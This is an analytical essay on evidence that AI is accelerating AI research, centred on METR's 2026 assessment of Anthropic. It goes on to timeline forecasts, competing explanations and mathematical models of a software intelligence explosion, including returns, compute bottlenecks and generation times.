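The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade.

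METR based the published part of its case on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

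METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed when it began in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding progress back. If the compute needed for thinking severely limited how many AI researchers Anthropic could run, METR should have found a shortage of compute. But outsiders cannot check this finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks.

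For now, AI mostly speeds up human researchers. METR writes that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

Doubling the rate of progress probably takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside training compute, so she reasons that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers' labour is only one input to better methods, alongside experiments, so labour would have to be four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easiest improvements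 are made first. At ten times, each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is worth more than a team of ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

Such reports have often been too optimistic. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's employees even four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

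Outsiders were slow to see the acceleration because part of it happened in models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Ord had warned in 2025 that a company using long thinking internally could considerably improve its best models before anyone outside knew.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged that the public version of the report, which Anthropic published in August, understated the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

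### What the AI Futures forecast rests on

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, made its forecasts much earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those humans were the best in the world.

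They calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. (Two to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7, so this is the 80% share measured on a logarithmic scale.) Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
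|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming software progress can sustain itself | During 2027 |
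| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on data from the same company, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source, and that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their model gives the earliest date, but the date moves later when they also require the speed-up in May 2026 to be only 1.2.

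Other evidence that does not depend on Anthropic's internal data agrees at least on the direction of change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on METR's evaluations of public models, and adds that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Other explanations and slower forecasts

METR ruled out growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but a company also uses compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Accounting for this extra compute, he attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI.

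On the same logarithmic scale, a 50% share of a twofold acceleration is a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.7. If the true acceleration is also lower, at 1.4 instead of twofold, as in METR's comparison across all developers, AI's contribution falls to about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and Lifland and colleagues would have had little reason to change their forecasts because of it.

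Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so data on its actual use could prove him wrong. If he is right, faster researchers speed up progress only as long as Anthropic keeps finding more chips for their experiments. Chip supply would then limit how quickly the speed-up could grow, even if the AI researchers became cheap.

Ord doubts that AI can yet do the most important parts of the research. In an interview in July 2026, before METR's report, he said coding may not be the bottleneck. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice the important conceptual problems and invent new architectures, and he thought AI had not shown it could do these things. Even if research were fully automated, he said, progress might level off as the work got harder. His median date for transformative AI was 2038. His 80% interval ran from about three years away to more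 than a hundred, though he could not rule out its arrival in nine months.

Ord's date differs from the AI Futures forecasts partly because they are for different events. Ord's date is for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of science. He explicitly excludes a period when AI is better than people at many things but there isn't enough compute to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher that costs $1,000 an hour could therefore arrive well before Ord's date without proving him wrong. But METR's results are evidence against a very slow start, since Anthropic seems to have got a large speed-up from AI that still cannot do the most important research on its own.

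### Figures that laboratories could publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee its actions, and how they allocate their compute. The compute figures could settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli if they listed compute for experiments separately for each quarter since early 2024. Tadepalli's explanation fails if that compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, but AI deserves less of the credit if it grew much faster.

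To show whether expensive thinking limits how many AI researchers it can run, a laboratory would also have to report how much compute its research agents use and how many hours of skilled human work they replace. Dividing the cost of the compute by those hours gives an hourly cost to compare with wages. If that cost is already well below $150 for most research tasks, long thinking is no longer much of an obstacle. If it is low for coding but above $1,000 for choosing experiments, we should still expect copies to be scarce and expensive, as Ord described, in the part of research that matters most.

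A direct trial would be better still. A laboratory could give comparable research teams the same compute for experiments but different amounts for AI thinking, such as the usual amount, a tenth of it and ten times as much. If the teams with a tenth took nearly as long as they would without AI, and those with ten times as much finished far sooner, the compute needed for thinking would be a major limit on the pace of research. If all three finished at about the same time, reducing the compute needed for thinking would do little to speed up takeoff until the laboratory had more compute for experiments or AI with better ideas.

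## What logarithmic returns imply in models of takeoff

A speed-up in AI research, like the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, leads to a fast takeoff only if the better AI it produces speeds up research again. This can happen even with log-linear returns. Each further gain in ability takes a multiple of the compute, but better software has the same effect as more compute, and a more able AI finds better software sooner. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance and optimization power both rise. Which rises faster depends on how much a gain in ability speeds up research and how quickly further improvements become harder to find, neither of which a log-linear chart shows.

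### Illustration: a feedback loop with log-linear returns

Let C be a laboratory's stock of hardware, which stays fixed, and let E be the efficiency of its software. Doubling E does as much for the AI as doubling the hardware, so the laboratory's effective compute is EC. Ability S rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

S = a × ln(EC)

If each extra unit of ability multiplies research speed by e^b, then research speed is proportional to e^(bS), which equals (EC)^(ab). The exponential cancels the logarithm, so research speed rises as a power of effective compute.

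Improvements also become harder to find. Let the research needed for each further 1% gain in efficiency rise as E^β. The percentage growth rate of E is proportional to research speed divided by this difficulty, and because C is fixed,

dE/dt ∝ E^(1 + ab − β)

If ab equals β, efficiency E grows exponentially. If ab is less than β, its percentage growth rate falls over time. If ab is greater than β, the rate keeps rising and E passes every finite level before a fixed date (a vertical asymptote), which is what "explosive" growth means here.

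Suppose a tenfold increase in effective compute triples research speed. Then 10^(ab) = 3, so ab is 0.48. The loop is explosive if difficulty doubles with every tenfold gain in efficiency (β = 0.30), but not if difficulty rises fivefold (β = 0.70). The table assumes the first tenfold gain takes 12 months.

| Tenfold gain in efficiency | Difficulty doubles each time | Difficulty rises fivefold each time |
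|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8 | 20 |
| Third | 5.3 | 33 |
| Fourth | 3.6 | 56 |
| All gains, without end | 36 months in total | no finite total |

Returns to effective compute are log-linear in both columns, since every tenfold gain adds the same number of points of ability. A straight line is therefore compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff. Its slope affects the speed, which is why the dispute over how steeply RL scales matters for takeoff. If a were half as large, ten times the effective compute would speed up research only 1.7-fold (the square root of three). Each tenfold gain would then take 15% longer than the last, even if difficulty only doubled.

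Greenblatt's guesses for Redwood Research help judge whether a tripling is realistic. He guesses that with ten times the effective compute, extra copies and higher speed together provide 3.75 times as much labour, and each copy's ability rises by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human professionals. He bases the ability figure partly on o1-preview, o1 and o3, each of which did about one standard deviation better than the last on the AIME and in programming contests. His rule for ability is itself log-linear. The extra labour alone would speed up research by less than 3.75 times, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and need chips for their experiments.

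### When research speed only keeps pace with ability

The illustration assumes that each unit of ability multiplies research speed. If research speed were merely proportional to ability, the equation would become

dE/dt ∝ E^(1 − β) × ln(EC)

When β is zero, improvements never get harder to find and the logarithm of effective compute grows exponentially, so effective compute itself grows doubly exponentially. If it took a year to rise from 10^6 to 10^12 times the level at which ability is zero, it would reach 10^24 times that level after two years and 10^48 after three. Growth would keep getting faster, but effective compute would not reach infinity in finite time.

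For any β above zero, percentage growth eventually falls, because any positive power of E outgrows its logarithm. Growth peaks when ln(EC) equals 1/β. With a β of 0.30, this happens at only 28 times the compute at which ability is zero. At a million times that zero-ability level, the next tenfold gain makes a system one sixth more able but doubles the difficulty, so its percentage growth falls by about 42%.

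Nobody has measured which link between ability and research speed is right. The power law seems more natural if the relevant measure of ability is the length of the tasks an AI can complete. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, AIs given ten times as many tokens could complete tasks about four times as long, even though test scores tend to rise only with the logarithm of compute. But an AI that can complete tasks four times as long does not necessarily do research four times as fast.

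### The same equation from counting researchers

Economists arrive at nearly the same equation without measuring ability at all. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord derives it from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, while β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. Suppose A is instead the efficiency with which AI researchers run, so that a fixed stock of hardware C supports CA of them. Replacing L with CA gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β. This is the equation from the illustration with λ in place of ab, and growth is explosive if λ exceeds β.

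In this version, AI researchers become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but never more intelligent. Ord therefore calls it a model of a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the exponents into a single number, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the illustration, r is ab/β, which is 1.6 when difficulty doubles and 0.68 when it rises fivefold.

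Their toy example begins with one AI that writes a paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they require 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the number of AIs in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of people working on them grew. Most of their figures come from earlier work by Epoch AI.

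| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

None of these estimates measures the cost of running an AI researcher. The image recognition estimate is for training compute, and its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The reinforcement learning estimate is for how much data is needed. The last row divides a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

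Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for better capabilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers also had more hardware each year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also gives estimates on both sides of 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect.

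Software progress can start fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which software first doubles in a month. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. With an r of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

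Hardware would probably not stay fixed for long either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy that spends part of its growing output on research, in several sectors whose discoveries help one another. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to an asymptote within six years. This forecast is for the whole economy, so it does not estimate r for software alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

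### Cheap thinking and able thinking

Counting researchers oddly implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one, so some number of first-year students would do better AI research than the person who led the work on the first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of inference compute.

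AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for takeoff. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with almost no compute, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same compute over all of them. If an AI could do every research task, but only by thinking for a very long time, a laboratory would have enough compute for the work of only a few researchers.

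Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 lets progress accelerate. The first figure relies on METR's time horizons and on an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks. The second is growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, divided by growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. When he draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of cases, and uncertainty about how fast it improves affects the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

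The estimates of how fast prices fall are therefore a rough proxy for efficiency growth. The next table removes a 1.4-fold yearly hardware improvement from each price trend, then divides the logarithm of what remains by the logarithm of staff growth.

| Source of the price trend | Yearly fall in price | Fall without cheaper hardware | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
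| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.3-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.0 |
| Roodman | 13-fold | 9.3-fold | 2.6 |

The choice of price index alone can change the result from slowing progress to rapid acceleration. Roodman's trend is the closest to a laboratory's own costs, but it includes shrinking profit margins. Staff numbers also leave out researchers' growing use of compute and AI assistance. Both problems make the implied returns too high. Even so, if prices are falling because software is improving, the argument that expensive thinking will soon become cheap also supports a stronger feedback loop.

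### Whether labour can replace experiments

Tadepalli leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well labour can replace that compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if σ is below 1, the available compute limits research speed no matter how many researchers there are.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies responded by increasing compute per employee so much that the estimate was 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

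The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models. Experiments of that size became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu based both estimates on the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed, from a single reported figure for OpenAI in 2024, that research always took a third as much compute as training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

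If σ is below 1, research speed eventually stops responding to better AI, and the growth rate in the illustration falls for any β above zero. How soon the cap matters depends heavily on the exact value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The usual formula produces this cap when σ is 0.83 and labour and compute start with equal weight. With the same starting weights, other values give very different caps:

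| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up with fixed compute for experiments |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 512 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.50 | 2 times |

A cap of 32 would still allow a fast takeoff. Software progress that would have taken ten years at the old rate would take less than four months, at least until improvements became much harder to find. A cap of 2 would allow little more acceleration than METR has already estimated at Anthropic.

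Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments on that scale. But if the best models were far larger by then, such small experiments might reveal little about them. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by catching mistakes beforehand and stopping runs as soon as the result is clear. They also suggest that AI researchers could work more on prompting and other methods that take little compute.

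The field's history gives some support to the sceptics. A guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important past advances, which could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) calls such evidence suggestive but shaky. It adds that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, which made an explosion look too unlikely.

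Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) conclude that time horizons must grow in proportion to compute, but their model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen. Standard growth models instead favor an explosion, according to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because they assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a billion. If work becomes harder to divide as the number of researchers grows, ab in the illustration shrinks over time, and a loop that starts out explosive may not stay explosive.

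### The length of one turn

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but a laboratory improves its AI in discrete rounds. It finds a better method, trains a model with it, and uses that model to search for the next method. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and shows that it determines whether a vertical asymptote is possible.

If every turn takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many turns can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is finite at every date, however large the gains are. An asymptote requires infinitely many turns in a finite period, so their lengths must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

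Ord proves that a vertical asymptote occurs exactly when the lengths of the turns have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. The gain per turn can even shrink, as long as the total keeps rising without limit.

The explosive column of the first table is an example if we treat each tenfold gain as one turn of the loop. The first turn takes 12 months, and each later turn takes two thirds as long as the one before it, until the turns reach a minimum length.

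| Shortest possible turn | Turns completed after 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinitely many | – |
| 1 month | 9 | 21 |
| 3 months | 6 | 10 |
| 6 months | 4 | 6 |
| 12 months | 3 | 4 |

With a minimum generation time of one month, the asymptote disappears, but efficiency still rises a billionfold in three years. With a minimum of six months, it rises ten-thousandfold. Both outcomes would be very fast by past standards, but they differ by a factor of 100,000 even though each generation contributes the same gain. Ord expects the generation time to stop falling at some point. Growth would then start out exponential at human speed, accelerate, become exponential again at machine speed, and finally level off as ability approached its limits.

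Ord adds that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no further effect on its own progress, each year would still bring a decade of development.

### How fast RL, pretraining and inference can turn

Ord gives only rough lengths for real loops: decades for a new way of making chips, months for better pretraining, and seconds for changes to the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). He suggests that governments require laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and RL.

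Sam McCandlish gave 10^26 operations as the upper limit on pretraining compute for most of the Claude models released in 2026. A run of that size would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Software ten times as efficient could either cut this to three days or produce a much better model in the same 29 days. A laboratory that always chose the better model would never shorten its pretraining runs. Greenblatt expects AI companies to move towards smaller and faster models after they automate their research, partly because long training runs would allow too few generations of models in a year.

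RL runs can take less compute, but they are also delayed by the time the model needs to write each attempt. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt of 32,000 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 128,000 takes 43 minutes. If every training step has to wait for a complete attempt, a thousand steps take at least a week with the shorter attempts and a month with the longer ones, however many chips the laboratory has. Engineers can avoid part of the wait by generating new attempts while the parameters are still changing, but long attempts still slow training, and tasks in which the model has to run an hour-long experiment slow it even more. OpenAI took about four months to go from o1 to o3.

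Developers can change how a model is used at inference far more quickly than they can train it. Within minutes they can give it more time to think, and an agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds. Ord expects such fast loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. More thinking only moves a model along its existing line of performance against log compute, and a better scaffold can shift that line only by a limited amount. Training the model to reproduce the results of long thinking improves it more, but each round then includes a training run. The quickest loops therefore seem to offer the least improvement, and sustained progress probably depends on how much laboratories can shorten the slower ones.

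### What early measurements can show

Suppose a laboratory in the illustration has made three tenfold gains in 12, 8 and 5.3 months. Those times don't show whether the acceleration will continue. If the trend holds, the laboratory will reach an asymptote in less than a year. But if the easy improvements have run out and difficulty now rises fivefold with each tenfold gain, the next three gains will take 5.6, 9.4 and 15.7 months.

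Ord makes the point in general. Let the growth of A be any function f(A) that stays positive. The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all the small steps on the way there:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth has an asymptote only if this integral is finite, which depends on f at levels far above any that a laboratory has reached. Measurements over a limited range can't show whether it is finite unless something else fixes the form of f. For the same reason, returns below 1 today don't prove that an explosion will never happen. Models that use a simple power of A assume a form for f, so they can forecast growth from one estimate of r.

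Acceleration is also weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks. If growth in some measure rises from 10% a month to 20%, then 30%, and so on, it outpaces every exponential but has no vertical asymptote. Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but thinks people should also look at how the returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall. Most estimates in the literature are close to 1, where small errors completely change the long-run result.

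### Taking the logarithm

The same history can be described as "diminishing returns" or "accelerating progress", depending on how progress is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, but Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so measured by those odds they have improved exponentially. In the version of the illustration where research speed is proportional to ability and β is zero, effective compute grows doubly exponentially, ability grows exponentially, and the logarithm of ability rises in a straight line.

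Whether there is an asymptote does not depend on this choice. If effective compute goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the same holds for any two measures that each grow without limit whenever the other does. The condition that ab must exceed β does not depend on the units either. Counting ability in half points doubles the number of units gained from each tenfold increase in compute but halves the effect of each unit on the logarithm of research speed, so ab stays the same.

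Measures with an upper limit behave differently. Accuracy on the AIME cannot exceed 100%, however much effective compute grows. Conversely, the average time an AI works before making a mistake becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, a level that is impressive but not impossible. Ord notes that METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, since it could become infinite for an AI that does every task of the kind METR tests without error but still lacks the creativity, or the ability to keep learning, that research may require.
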